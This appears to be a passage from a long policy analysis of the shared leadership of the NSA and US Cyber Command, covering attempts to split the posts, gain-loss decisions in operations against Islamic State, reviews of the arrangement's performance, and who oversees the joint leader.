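That reorganisation could make a split harder in the short run. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* reports that Rudd planned to begin it in mid-October and finish by January 2027, and that an NSA restructuring begun a decade earlier under Rogers remains unfinished. Few officials would want to change the agency's leadership partway through. On the other hand, Infobae reports that Rudd is putting the revived hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, under the new director for global intelligence rather than the one for combat support. The unit would therefore be on the intelligence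 side of the agency if the posts were separated.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the FY2027 defence bill would order an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organisation and resources it needs for its growing responsibilities. The bill would also set up a pilot programme letting the command hire contractors to gain and maintain access to networks. If the pilot worked, the command would rely less on the NSA for such access, which the certification conditions require it to be able to obtain for itself.

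### The proposed cyber service

A new military service for cyberspace would be a larger change. On 3 June 2026 the Commission on Cyber Force Generation recommended how to build one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies had set up the commission with a project at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The service would start with about 20,000 active-duty personnel, up to 5,000 in the National Guard and 6,000 civilians, at an initial cost of $10 billion to $11 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the plan. It could sit within the Department of the Army or have its own department. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee the same month proposed a version under the Department of Homeland Security.

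A separate cyber service would recruit, train and equip people for Cyber Command, as the existing services do now, and one officer could still lead both the command and the NSA. But the Congressional Research Service says the question of whether to create such a service goes "hand-in-hand" with that of the dual hat.

The commission's active-duty force would be about three times the size of today's Cyber Mission Force, with careers built around cyber operations. That should help the command meet the conditions on training and force readiness, making a split easier to certify. But the new service would also take over much of the training and purchasing that the command now does for itself. This would shrink the joint leader's job and weaken the old argument that it is too big for one person. The upheaval would also be a reason to avoid other changes for the first few years. Some former Cyber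 Command officials already argue that a new service would disrupt readiness at a bad moment, and they would presumably object more strongly to creating one and splitting the posts at the same time.

### Explaining the dual hat's survival

Supporters of a split never formed a lasting group, partly because they wanted it for different reasons. Clapper's side in 2013 thought the joint leader had too much power. Carter thought the NSA was holding the command back, while some intelligence officials, according to The Record, believe the command hoards the NSA's resources. Defenders of the joint post have made much the same argument since 2013, that the command needs the NSA and one leader makes sure it gets what it needs.

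Dependence of this kind appears in every attempt. Alexander used it as an argument in 2013, it made officials hesitate in 2017, and it underlies the six-year estimate of 2025. The evidence is weaker for the common claim that dependence grows the longer the two organisations share, making a split harder each year. Nakasone told Congress that the dependencies had decreased, and the jump from a one-year estimate to a six-year one may reflect only a different definition of a split. The attempts do show that sharing can last without growing, because the organisations have little reason to prepare for separate leaders while they have one. An AGI project that started under a single head for the sake of speed could easily get into the same position.

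The legal default only partly explains why the attempts failed. It did not exist in 2013, and in 2016 Congress used it to stop a split it already opposed. It probably delayed Mattis in 2017. Its clearest effect was in December 2020, when Miller needed Milley's signature and did not get it. In 2025 the administration gave up before certification became an issue. It would have met the same obstacle, because Gen. Dan Caine, who by then held Milley's former post as Chairman, had written that the relationship should remain in place because it let both organisations do better than either could alone.

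Support in Congress for the dual hat has been unusually steady across party lines. McCain, a Republican, opposed a Democratic president's plan to separate the posts, and four years later Smith, a Democrat, opposed a Republican president's plan. In 2025 the dual hat was defended by Don Bacon and Mike Rounds, the Republicans who chaired the armed services subcommittees on cyber issues, and by Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Partisanship therefore cannot explain their position, but institutional interest might explain some of it, since most of them sat on the committees that oversee Cyber Command. Their positions also differed slightly. Bacon said that separate commands would create dysfunction, while Warner warned against "premature termination", which leaves room for a split later. Congressional support also cannot explain why the posts stayed joined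 in 2013, when the executive branch made the decision internally.

Every holder of both posts from Alexander to Rudd has defended the arrangement in some form. Alexander was about to retire and had no job to protect, and these officers know the work better than almost anyone else, so it would be too cynical to attribute their support to ambition. But a president is unlikely to nominate someone who thinks the posts should be separate, so their agreement is partly a result of how presidents choose them. The incumbent's view seems to have mattered most in 2013, when Alexander helped change Obama's mind. Rogers's testimony in 2016 gave McCain useful support, but McCain had made his threat before Rogers answered.

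The arrangement may also have lasted because it works. Milley and Caine both thought so, and a review under Biden in 2022 found substantial benefits in keeping it. The 2025 attempt offers some further support, since people who came to office inclined towards a split were satisfied with how one officer ran both organisations. But the main reason The Record's sources gave for keeping the posts together was the time and effort of separating them. That could also be a reason to keep an arrangement that worked badly, as long as it did not work badly enough to justify six years of disruption. None of the attempts got far enough to show how the NSA and Cyber Command would perform under two permanent leaders.

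## How does one leader choose between collecting intelligence and acting on it?

Ash Carter wanted separate leaders partly because he believed the NSA had protected its own collection at the expense of attacks on Islamic State. Once American operators have access to an enemy network, someone must decide whether to use that access for an attack or keep it secret to continue collecting intelligence. This choice is known as a gain-loss decision.

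### Weighing one access

Suppose the NSA has been reading messages on a foreign army's server for months. Cyber Command learns of the access and wants to wipe the server on the morning of an offensive to keep the army's units from coordinating. The wipe would probably reveal the intrusion. The army would then rebuild the server, change its passwords, search its other machines and perhaps warn its allies. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Warriors, Cyber Spies Struggle to Strike Balance* describes the same problem with Islamic State, whose members could tell one another how the Americans had got in, so the NSA lost sources on machines that nobody had attacked.

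Someone therefore has to compare the military effect of the wipe with everything the NSA would otherwise have learned from the server. In an invented example, the operators value the attack at 6 and the collectors value the access at 10 on the same scale, and the attack is certain to end the access. A leader who weights the two equally leaves the server alone. If he counts military value *w* times as heavily as intelligence value, he attacks only when 6*w* is greater than 10, so *w* must exceed about 1.67. He would still refuse at a weight of 1.5 but would attack at a weight of 2.

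The choice depends on the estimates as much as on the weights. If the army has only an even chance of noticing the intrusion, the expected loss falls from 10 to 5, and a leader with equal weights attacks. So a leader who wants to attack can accept the operators' optimistic guess about detection without admitting his preference, and one who would rather keep listening can accept the collectors' pessimistic guess. In real decisions there are no agreed numbers, and the staffs who supply the guesses usually care which option the leader chooses.

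An attack can also produce intelligence. Carter said that disrupting Islamic State's communications could push the group onto older technologies that were easier to intercept, according to Fox News' *US cyberattacks can expose Islamic State communications*. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) cites a case in Iraq described by Gen. Stephen Townsend. American forces interfered with communications from an Islamic State headquarters, and its leaders moved to their backup command posts, revealing where the posts were. In such a case, the collectors would get back part of the 10 they had lost.

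Chesney (2017) notes in *Should NSA and CYBERCOM Split?* that the conflict between collecting intelligence and acting on it is as old as signals intelligence, but he suspects that it arises more often in computer networks and is harder to work around there. A wartime navy that had broken an enemy's code still sank ships with torpedoes, and it could send a reconnaissance plane first so that the enemy would think the plane had found them. Attackers on the foreign army's server would get in through the same security hole as the collectors.

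If the NSA and Cyber Command had separate heads, the commander would ask to disable the server and the NSA director would refuse. Neither could give the other orders, so unless they reached a deal, one of them would take the dispute to a superior. A single head can settle it himself without reporting it, even if the two staffs argue just as fiercely. The Secretary of Defense might then see that the server was still running but not learn that anyone had wanted to disable it.

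### The campaign against Islamic State

The main public case of this choice began in 2016. In April, President Obama confirmed for the first time that the United States was conducting cyber operations against Islamic State, as the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee (2016) recalled at a hearing in June. Defense Secretary Ash Carter wanted to disrupt the group's command and control, movement of money, hold over the population and recruitment abroad, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM's First Combat Operation*.

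In May the military set up a task force, Joint Task Force Ares, to develop malware and use it to damage the group's networks, computers and phones. It was led by Paul Nakasone, who later held both posts. The task force answered to the head of Cyber Command rather than to the general running the war in the Middle East. Its orders, which Martelle analyses, also required it to coordinate with intelligence bodies, including one whose name is redacted, so that their operations did not conflict.

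Cyber Command's largest attack, Glowing Symphony, targeted Islamic State's propaganda. A Marine reservist on the task force, whom reporters call only Neil, had spent months tracing videos and magazines back to their sources. He noticed that the group distributed its material worldwide through just ten core accounts and servers, according to Aspen Public Radio. The idea for the attack came from someone working in the basement of the NSA, the agency that collects intelligence.

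Under the rules of the time, other departments and agencies then reviewed the plan, a process described in U.S. Cyber Command's heavily redacted *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*. Some formally "non-concurred". The command arranged meetings between senior leaders to win them over, but could not resolve every objection, so its commander, Rogers, took the remaining ones to Carter. Committees of deputy heads and then of cabinet members met to settle them, and the planners adjusted the operation. The operation was authorized on 8 November 2016, initially for 30 days, and was still going the following July.

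Officials objected for more than one reason. *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) cites former officials who said that the argument was about the operation's scope, and that in some cases it was "a classic debate of collect vs destroy". But cabinet members also argued over whether to notify allies, particularly Germany, whose territory held computers that Islamic State was using. According to a Washington Post report that Chesney quotes, the CIA, the State Department and the FBI feared losing those countries' cooperation. Rogers could not use his dual hat to settle such a dispute, because he ran neither the CIA nor the State Department. Chesney points out that a joint leader can resolve only the conflict between collecting and attacking.

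Cyber Command judged the operation a success that had taken up Islamic State's time and resources, but it was assessing its own work. Outside evidence is limited. Audrey Alexander, a researcher at George Washington University, found that English-language extremist activity on Twitter rose and fell repeatedly until November 2016, when it dropped markedly and did not recover. Martelle treats the timing as an intriguing correlation, which seems right, because the battle for Mosul had begun the month before and the group was also losing on the battlefield. But in June 2017 the New York Times reported, in a passage Chesney quotes, that the group's communications hubs reappeared almost as quickly as the Americans tore them down.

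### Did Rogers favour collection?

Carter stated the complaint most fully after leaving office, in *A Lasting Defeat*. He wrote that whenever Cyber Command produced something useful, the intelligence community "tended to delay or try to prevent its use" for fear of losing intelligence. He added that he would have understood this if the military had been getting a steady stream of intelligence it could act on, but it was not. In terms of the invented example, he thought the collectors were claiming 10 for an access worth much less.

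This account deserves weight because it comes from a Secretary of Defense who took part in the events. But he blamed the intelligence community in general and did not name Rogers in the passage. He also wrote that the command "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques", which would have slowed the campaign regardless of anyone's views on collection.

Other evidence also suggests that the command wasn't ready. In July 2016 defense officials told the Washington Post that it was still finding the right staff and lacked a full set of tools for an enemy so unlike the states it had trained to fight. It also had hardly any experience. One official said he could count its operations over roughly a decade on fewer than two fingers, according to C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020).

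Press reports from 2016 and 2017 do not establish that intelligence was winning out over the war effort. A senior military official told the Post that Carter's circle had come to believe it was, "whether or not it's true". A New York Times report, preserved in News Sniffer's *U.S. Cyberweapons, Used Against Iran and North Korea, Are a Disappointment*, says that Carter went to Fort Meade several times to complain about the slow pace. Former officials told the paper that Rogers's organisations were too focused on traditional espionage. They also thought the organisations were too attached to elaborate sabotage of the kind used against Iran and North Korea, which is a complaint about the type of attack rather than about favouring intelligence.

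The declassified assessments show Cyber Command, under Rogers, pushing Glowing Symphony forward while other agencies objected. They do not show him blocking an attack to protect the NSA's access. This is limited evidence in his favour, because Cyber Command developed the campaign under pressure from Carter and the records cover a single operation that went ahead.

The rules of the time also made a bias towards collection much easier to hide than a bias towards attack. A joint leader who wanted to attack had to send his plan to other agencies, any of which could object, but he could keep collecting just by not sending a plan. No other agency would review that decision, so it would leave little trace outside his own headquarters. If Rogers did favour collection, the evidence would consist mainly of attacks that were never formally proposed, and the released files on Glowing Symphony are the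 wrong place to look for them. Carter could see that little was happening, but he could not easily tell how often the reason was a lack of tools and how often it was Rogers's judgement about intelligence.

Even if Rogers leaned towards collection, he may have been right. Chesney thinks so, because the short-lived results reported in 2017 suggest that the attacks were worth less than their supporters had assumed. If Islamic State could replace a server within days, an attack that looked like a 6 might have been a 2, and a leader would have had to count operational value more than five times as heavily to justify it. The comparison also depends on the lasting value of the access, and so on what the NSA learned from it. Carter thought the NSA had not learned much, but nobody outside the government can check because that information remains secret.

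The intelligence side was unhappy with the arrangement too. James Clapper, who represented the intelligence agencies as DNI, told the Senate that he did not think the dual hat was in the best interest of the NSA or the intelligence community, according to vLex's *Roles, Responsibilities of Cyber*. Complaints from both sides could mean either that Rogers struck a fair balance or that he served neither side well, and the public record does not show which.

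### Who would decide after a split?

GAO's *Defense Cybersecurity* (2017) reports that Pentagon officials thought a single leader could make decisions faster. Two leaders who disagreed might have to ask "the Secretary of Defense and/or Director of National Intelligence" to settle the dispute.

The "and/or" doesn't settle which of the two officials decides, which Chesney (2017) treats as the most important question in *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?*. Both have a stake in the result, because the Secretary is responsible for winning wars and the DNI for the intelligence the President receives. If the DNI decides, Cyber Command will probably feel cheated, and if the Secretary decides, the NSA and the DNI probably will. For this reason, Chesney considers it a mistake that GAO asked only the Defense Department for its views.

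The Director of National Intelligence can't give Cyber Command orders, so a Director who wanted the server left alone would have to persuade the Secretary of Defense, who can, or go to the President. If the leadership of the NSA and Cyber Command were split with no further rules, the Secretary would therefore usually decide, and a Secretary with Carter's views would often choose to attack.

Chesney expects Cyber Command to win most disputes even before anyone appeals. If the NSA keeps reading from a server, the command can still wipe it later, but once the command wipes it, the access is usually gone and there is nothing left to argue about. The NSA's director would win only by anticipating the attack and finding someone senior enough to stop it in time.

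Alexander feared the opposite in 2013, that a separate NSA would withhold its help, and Chesney takes that risk seriously too. The two predictions are compatible, because the outcome should depend on who has access to the network. If Cyber Command has its own way in, it can act first and leave the NSA to react. But if only the NSA has a way in, its director can prevent an attack by not mentioning it, and Cyber Command may never know that the server was within reach. As Cyber Command develops its own access, which Congress has made a condition of any split, attack should increasingly prevail over collection.

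A joint leader prevents both outcomes, provided he takes both missions seriously. He knows what each organisation can reach and has no reason to hide an access from himself. This is probably the best argument for the dual hat in gain-loss decisions. But the arrangement depends heavily on one person's judgement, and Carter's frustration shows how hard that judgement is to assess, even for that person's superior.

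### A formal procedure between agencies

The remaining option is to give the decision to a group. Chesney considers a committee with members from both sides but notes that voting would reproduce the problem, since the side with more members would win. He suggests giving the military and the intelligence community equal votes and adding a third party, such as the national security adviser, to break ties. The adviser works for the President and runs neither organisation, but has little time for disputes over individual servers, so the committee could handle only larger ones.

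Parts of a procedure already existed in 2016. An agreement known as the Trilateral Memorandum, which predates Cyber Command and covers both network attack and network exploitation, required operators to deconflict their targets with the intelligence community. Each attack mission also needed a package of four documents:

- an "Intelligence Technical Gain Loss Assessment", which covers the choice described here;
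- an assessment of the political and military consequences;
- a legal review;
- a plan of the operation.

Glowing Symphony tested this process under a joint leader, with mixed results. The 30-day assessment says the meetings and briefings were extremely time-consuming. Volz quotes its finding that the time spent on objections "prevented" the command from doing something, now redacted, "as originally designed". But the assessment also says the objections were resolved in a way that respected the agencies' interests and let the operation achieve its desired effect. Both statements can be true if the delay disrupted only one part of the plan. The command had also rarely used the rule for taking objections to the Secretary before, and its inexperience probably added to the delay.

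U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* reported that daily deconfliction with other agencies had "worked well". The command still wanted faster rulings on objections and changes to the Trilateral Memorandum, which it thought placed unnecessary restrictions on the regional commanders who ask for its help. Such complaints are to be expected from the party that had to wait for permission, and they do not show that the objections were foolish. A cyber commander had little reason to raise some of the agencies' concerns himself, such as the reaction in Germany.

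The Trump administration sided with Cyber Command. In 2018 it replaced Obama's rules with classified ones that require less interagency review, and Volz reports that frustration over Glowing Symphony was one of the motives. The change makes attacks quicker. It also removes some of the outside scrutiny that a joint leader faced when he wanted to attack, so he can now settle more gain-loss decisions alone, whether he chooses to attack or to keep collecting. The government has not disclosed how much of the old paperwork survives.

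A better procedure would need a rule for whether an attack can proceed during a dispute. If it must wait, the collectors can win by stalling until the offensive is over. If it can proceed unless someone stops it in time, Cyber Command has the advantage Chesney describes. Sending the dispute automatically to a named official after a short deadline would limit both problems, but the conflict of interest would remain if that official were the Secretary or the DNI.

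None of this requires splitting the posts. The 2016 procedure operated under the dual hat, and its main gap was that it covered attacks but not refusals to attack. The government could close much of that gap by letting a regional commander appeal to the Secretary when the joint leader rejects a request for an attack in order to protect intelligence. The joint leader would then have to explain his reasons in writing, and the Secretary would learn of disputes that now end with the joint leader. An AGI project whose systems both collected intelligence and acted on it would need something similar.

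Congress has shown some interest in how these choices are made. In December 2020, Chesney noted that the pending defence bill would have ordered a study of the Pentagon's deconfliction procedures, including "intelligence gain-loss decisions made by Cyber Command". The dual hat was then ten years old, and lawmakers were still asking how its holder made these decisions, although he was supposed to be the person best placed to make them.

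## Do the NSA and Cyber Command perform better under one leader?

The officers who have held both posts think the NSA and Cyber Command perform better under one leader, and they cite operations that they say went well. A fair test would compare how the two perform under one head with how they perform under separate heads while still sharing staff, tools and buildings. They have had one head since 2010, so their record does not allow this comparison. The public evidence consists of officials' opinions, one unpublished review and a few operations.

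### GAO's survey of the Pentagon

For its 2017 report, GAO collected opinions from inside the Defense Department. It read briefing papers that Cyber Command and the Joint Staff had written for their own leaders, and interviewed officials at the NSA, Cyber Command and the office of the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer. It also sent a questionnaire to 25 parts of the department. Fourteen gave full answers about the dual hat: Cyber Command, six combatant commands, four combat support agencies and three offices under the Secretary of Defense. Nine others sent background information without opinions, and two did not reply. GAO also asked the four military services, which supply Cyber Command's people, but none is among the fourteen.

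Officials named three advantages. Senior leaders could see into both organisations, which encouraged joint planning and testing. A dispute could go to one boss for a final decision instead of up two chains of command. And the organisations could share infrastructure and training under agreed rules. Officials also named five disadvantages:

- Other commands feared that Cyber Command would get the NSA's help ahead of them.
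- Cyber Command's heavy use of the NSA's tools made it more likely that outsiders would discover them.
- The two jobs might be too much for one person.
- The two staffs came into conflict when a mission could not serve both military and intelligence aims.
- Many personnel found it hard to follow how the two organisations divided their resources.

GAO endorsed none of these points, and officials told its auditors that the Pentagon had no official position on them.

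The list describes how the dual hat might help or hurt, but not by how much. GAO attributed views to "several" components without counting them. Chesney called GAO's discussion of each point "exceedingly thin" and noted that GAO had not published the documents and interview notes behind it. The answers also predate 2018, when Cyber Command became a full combatant command and completed its force. One answer still stands out because everyone who gave it worked for the leader in question. Officials from both the NSA and Cyber Command agreed that the range of issues could overwhelm a single leader as the command matured.

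### The Dunford review

A year later Paul Nakasone, newly in both posts, assessed the arrangement himself in a 90-day review for Defense Secretary Jim Mattis and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He recommended keeping one leader for the next two years, according to a Washington Post report summarised by MeriTalk. Mattis had nearly recommended a split that year, with Chris Inglis, a former NSA deputy chief, as the agency's first civilian head. Nakasone advised against it, according to The Record's *New review will examine NSA and Cyber Command’s ‘dual hat’ structure*.

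In 2022 the Biden administration asked someone more independent, retired general and former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Joseph Dunford, to lead a review for Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines. One source told The Record that the other three members, all serving officials, had no vested interest in the outcome, but Michael Sulmeyer had advised Nakasone, Susan Hennessey had been an NSA lawyer, and Austin Long worked for the Joint Staff.

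The group worked for a few months at most. It consulted senators and the staff of the intelligence and armed services committees, and it met Nakasone. It also interviewed practitioners at various levels and found that many former opponents of the dual hat had come to see its value, according to The CyberWire's summary of another Washington Post report. Support from former opponents is stronger evidence than support from people who never doubted the arrangement, but the public does not know who these former opponents were, or whether results persuaded them or they had just got used to it.

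The administration did not publish the review, and descriptions of it differ. The group had no mandate to make a formal recommendation and made none, but its members agreed that the benefits of a single leader outweighed the drawbacks, according to The Record's *Review of NSA, Cyber Command leadership structure ends without official recommendation*. A few months later, *Posture Statement of General Paul M. Nakasone* (2023) quoted the review as finding "substantial benefits that present compelling evidence for retaining the existing structure". Nakasone added in his own words that protecting the country in cyberspace would be "more costly and less decisive" under two leaders. His successor, Timothy Haugh, later presented that claim in almost the same words as the review's conclusion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nakasone may have been paraphrasing the review without saying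 so, or Haugh may have mistaken Nakasone's opinion for a finding.

The main accounts are compatible, because a group can find the evidence for an arrangement compelling without formally recommending it. Haugh said the Secretary, the DNI and the Chairman decided afterwards to keep one leader. It is less clear who wrote the sentence Nakasone quoted. He credited the report to a "Senior Steering Group" of defence and intelligence leaders and did not mention Dunford. If those leaders wrote their own summary of the work of Dunford's group, the strongest language may be theirs.

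Haines's office gave the most informative description. Its spokeswoman, Nicole de Haay, said the review had found substantial benefits and "no significant adverse impacts" on intelligence, cyber operations or defence "that would justify terminating the arrangement". This does not rule out harms too small to justify a split, and she added that the review had identified areas for further study. Still, her statement counts for more than Nakasone's because it came from the DNI's office, which had wanted separate leaders when James Clapper was director.

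Gavin Wilde, who had worked at the NSA and the National Security Council, told The Record that generals asked to "grade their own homework" tend to report that everything is working. This is a little unfair to Dunford, who was retired and had never run either organisation. But it is a good argument for publishing at least part of the reasoning, so that readers can judge it for themselves.

### Elections and Ukraine

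Supporters of the dual hat most often cite the defence of American elections. Foreign attempts at cyber interference escalated in 2016. For the 2018 midterms, the NSA and Cyber Command formed the Russia Small Group, which worked with other military commands, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. They ran a joint Election Security Group in 2020 and again in 2022. Nakasone described the group's job as coordinating cybersecurity, intelligence and operations so that the FBI and Homeland Security could protect the vote and act against foreign groups.

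Officials have said more about this work than about its results. In *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Timothy D. Haugh* (2023), Haugh wrote that he had co-led the 2018 group and led Cyber Command's side of the 2020 one, and that the scale of operations and partnerships had grown "exponentially". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026), Nakasone recalled in March 2026 that his forces had spent months dismantling adversaries' infrastructure before the midterms. He had also told the Senate that the 2022 midterms passed without significant foreign interference. The lack of significant interference could mean that this work succeeded, but it could also mean that foreign governments tried less hard or that other agencies stopped them.

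A bigger difficulty is that one officer also held both posts in 2016, so a change in the number of leaders cannot explain the improvement by 2018. By then, Cyber Command had a complete force, the administration had loosened the rules for attacks, and politicians badly wanted the midterms protected. A defender of the joint post could reply that a single leader allowed both organisations to respond quickly once they had the means and the orders. That may well be true, but comparing the two elections does not show that two leaders would have been slower. The FBI and Homeland Security took part under their own heads, but they are only a partial guide to how well separate leaders can cooperate, since passing the FBI a warning is simpler than agreeing on an attack that uses the NSA's access.

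The other common example is Ukraine. In December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion, Cyber Command sent ten people there to look for intruders on Ukrainian networks. The Record reported that the team grew to 30 and relayed what it learned to both the command and the NSA. By March 2023 the command had made 40 such deployments, to 21 countries, and its work had led to the public release of more than 90 malware samples. The command does therefore give the NSA something in return for its help, but it would have had little reason to keep these discoveries from a separately led NSA, because the NSA could help it understand them.

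### Can one person do both jobs?

Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee in 2022, said that each organisation would benefit from a leader with "a sole focus" on it. An article in The Cipher Brief argued that even the most senior officer cannot manage two large bureaucracies well. Haugh disagreed when he was nominated in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom-NSA nominee argues severing dual hat would be ‘time consuming, more complex’*.

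There is a reasonable case that one person can lead both organizations. The NSA's deputy director oversees much of the agency's daily work, and Cyber Command has a deputy commander too. Other officers also hold two demanding posts, and GAO gives the example of the head of US European Command, who is also NATO's military commander in Europe. But both of those jobs are military commands, whereas the head of Cyber Command also runs an intelligence agency that serves civilian departments and the President.

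Relying on deputies also weakens the case for a joint leader. If the deputies can make most decisions, the NSA and Cyber Command already have separate heads for most purposes, and the joint leader matters mainly in the few disputes that reach him. If he has to settle matters every day, his workload is still a concern. The government has published nothing about how he divides his time, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

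### Dependence and the NSA's resources

One complaint is that Cyber Command drains the NSA. NSA officials told GAO that they used the agency's own resources to acquire capabilities for the command, and Cyber Command officials answered that they tracked the money as the law required. Chesney thinks better procedures could fix this without splitting the leadership. They could fix the accounting, but charging the command for a linguist's time would not make up for the intelligence she would otherwise have produced for the NSA.

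The worry about exposed tools is more serious. Each time Cyber Command uses an NSA tool against a foreign army's server, that army may find the tool and study it. The subject was sensitive in 2017 because a group called the Shadow Brokers had published stolen NSA tools, and attackers then used one of them in the WannaCry and NotPetya malware outbreaks. Chesney accepts that more use increases the risk but points out that GAO neither estimated the increase nor weighed it against the benefits. A separate NSA director might lend fewer tools, which would protect them but leave Cyber Command with fewer to use in its operations.

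Officials also suggested to GAO that the dual hat had caused the command's dependence on the agency. Chesney thinks the dependence came first, because the command needed the NSA from the start, but he finds it plausible that the arrangement became a crutch. Josh Lospinoso, one of the command's founding members, told Axios' *Codebook* that the command could become independent sooner by concentrating on poorly defended "cyber physical" systems (computers that control machinery) instead of copying or relying on the NSA's expertise in information technology. That might work, but partly because those targets are easier, and the command would still need the NSA's help against a well-defended military network.

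GAO suggested formal agreements as a substitute for the joint leader, but by 2017 officials had only an unapproved draft, CyberScoop reported. Jim Langevin, a Democrat who then chaired the House panel on cyber issues, asked in 2022 what problem a split would solve. That is a fair question if only performance matters, because a split has drawbacks and would be justified only if the command fought better or the NSA collected more intelligence.

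### Slow reviews

Schoka (2019), who worked at Cyber Command, described slow approvals under the dual hat, although its defenders mostly cite speed as its advantage. Getting permission from Army intelligence, Cyber Command and the NSA to publish his article took almost two months, longer than writing it. He wrote that Cyber Command's reviews of real operations were similarly repetitive and even slower. He also thought that the command had adopted the NSA's caution and become too risk-averse for an organisation meant to attack.

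The delay to Schoka's article is weak evidence about military operations, and one of the three reviewers had nothing to do with the dual hat. A split might not remove the duplication either. The NSA would still want to review any operation that used its tools, and its director would no longer be responsible for Cyber Command's interests as well. But Schoka's account does weaken the argument that a joint leader speeds up decisions. The joint leader had authority over both organizations' procedures and evidently had not merged them. GAO's officials and Schoka may both be right, if proposals move slowly through the two staffs but the leader decides quickly once they arrive.

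### Attacks that look like spying

Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has raised another objection, that adversaries cannot tell American attacks from American spying. A hidden program that the foreign army's technicians find on their server might be there to copy messages or to wipe the machine during a war. If they know that one officer runs both the spies and the attackers, and that the two share tools, they have more reason to assume it is meant for an attack and retaliate. Separate organisations might make ordinary espionage look less threatening.

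The best reply is that the two activities are technically indistinguishable, a point that Schoka attributes to Michael Hayden, a former NSA director. A second leader at Fort Meade would not change the program on the server. Separate tools might help, but only if the technicians could recognise whose tools they had found, which the NSA works hard to prevent. The army would also have to believe that the agency never passes its access to the command. Separating the tools might therefore make signals clearer, but it is doubtful that separating the leaders would.

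### What an independent study could measure

The Congressional Research Service has raised the possibility of a study done outside the Defense Department and the DNI's office. Such a study would also need independent witnesses, because most of those who have publicly praised the dual hat's performance held the joint post, were nominated for it or worked under someone who held it. When the National Academies began a congressionally chartered study of how to organise the military's cyber forces, Haugh and Nakasone, who had both held the post, testified at the first hearing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service*. It makes sense to ask them, but investigators would also need to hear from the regional commanders who depend on both organisations.

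Broad outcomes would be weak evidence of whether the two organisations perform better under one leader. In March 2026 the four Senate-confirmed officers who led both between 2010 and 2025 said that the United States had not achieved deterrence in cyberspace. This reflects poorly on their tenure, but several of them blamed the lack of a clear definition of deterrence, a problem that splitting the leadership would not have fixed.

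Records of ordinary requests would be more useful. The NSA also supports combatant commands that do not share its director, so investigators with security clearances could compare how long it took to answer similar requests from those commands and from Cyber Command, how often it refused and how many people it assigned. Faster help for Cyber Command would suggest the shared leader matters. If the other commands waited longer as a result, it would also confirm their complaint about favouritism. Investigators could check whether foreign defenders discovered the tools the NSA lent to Cyber Command sooner than those it kept for itself. They could also examine the leader's calendar and count how many disputes between the NSA and Cyber Command reached him.

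The government could test something close to separate leadership without separating the posts. For six months, the joint leader could leave every shared decision to his two deputies, who would have to agree in writing, and step in only when they failed to agree. The deputies would probably cooperate better than two independent heads, because they would know that one boss would judge them both. Frequent deadlock would therefore be stronger evidence for the dual hat than any general's testimony. If the deputies settled nearly everything within hours, the argument from speed would be much weaker.

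## Who can check or remove the person who holds both posts?

The joint leader can settle most disputes between the NSA and Cyber Command without telling anyone outside, so it matters who can question or dismiss him. Many officials and committees oversee one of the two organisations, but below the President, only the Secretary of Defense has authority over both.

### Checks on each post

| Who checks | Reach over the NSA | Reach over Cyber Command |
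|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense | Runs the agency, in consultation with the DNI | Gives the command its orders, under the President |
| DNI | Sets priorities for collection and has a say in choosing the director | No authority over military operations |
| Intelligence committees of Congress | Oversee the agency's collection and question nominees for director | Only activities that count as intelligence work |
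| Armed services committees of Congress | Hear each year how the agency works with the command | Oversee the command and question nominees for commander |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Rules on some surveillance | No role in approving attacks |
| Each organisation's inspector general | The President appoints one, with the Senate's consent | One serves on the commander's own staff |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reviews counterterrorism programmes | Little or none |

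The DNI has more influence over who gets the joint job than over what that person does as commander of Cyber Command. *Executive Order 12333* (1981), as amended in 2008, requires the Secretary of Defense to get the DNI's agreement before recommending an NSA director to the President. If the two cannot agree, either may take the matter to the President. The order has no such rule for Cyber Command, but because one officer fills both posts, a DNI who objects to the Secretary's candidate for NSA director can also delay the choice of Cyber Command's commander.

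The closest Congress comes to reviewing the NSA and Cyber Command jointly is a yearly briefing on how they work together. According to the Congressional Research Service, the briefing goes to the "congressional defense committees", which the notes in the U.S. Code define as the armed services and appropriations committees. This leaves out the intelligence committees, which know most about the NSA's collection. They can ask for the same information, and some senators sit on both kinds of committee, so the gap is smaller than the definition suggests.

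Congress can have trouble finding out even whether a particular order was given. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth reportedly told Cyber Command to stop offensive operations against Russia for one day, and the Pentagon reportedly denied it. Nine months later, the Congressional Research Service still said Congress might wish to clarify whether the order existed.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret and rules on government requests for surveillance, such as a request to make a telephone company hand over records. The President's Review Group, which reported to President Obama in December 2013 after the Snowden disclosures, described a large limit on the court's reach. Almost any internet message may travel through equipment outside the United States, even one an American sends to a neighbour. The group wrote that when this happens, the surveillance law does not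 apply and broader executive authorities govern the collection.

The NSA's inspector general is much more independent than Cyber Command's. A 2014 law made the NSA's inspector general a presidential appointee subject to Senate confirmation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Authorization Legislation* (2014). Cyber Command's inspector general works for the commander, and so is a weak check on him if he comes under suspicion. By statute, that official audits purchases and contracts and carries out any other inspections assigned. The Defense Department's inspector general is better placed to examine both organisations, since both belong to the department.

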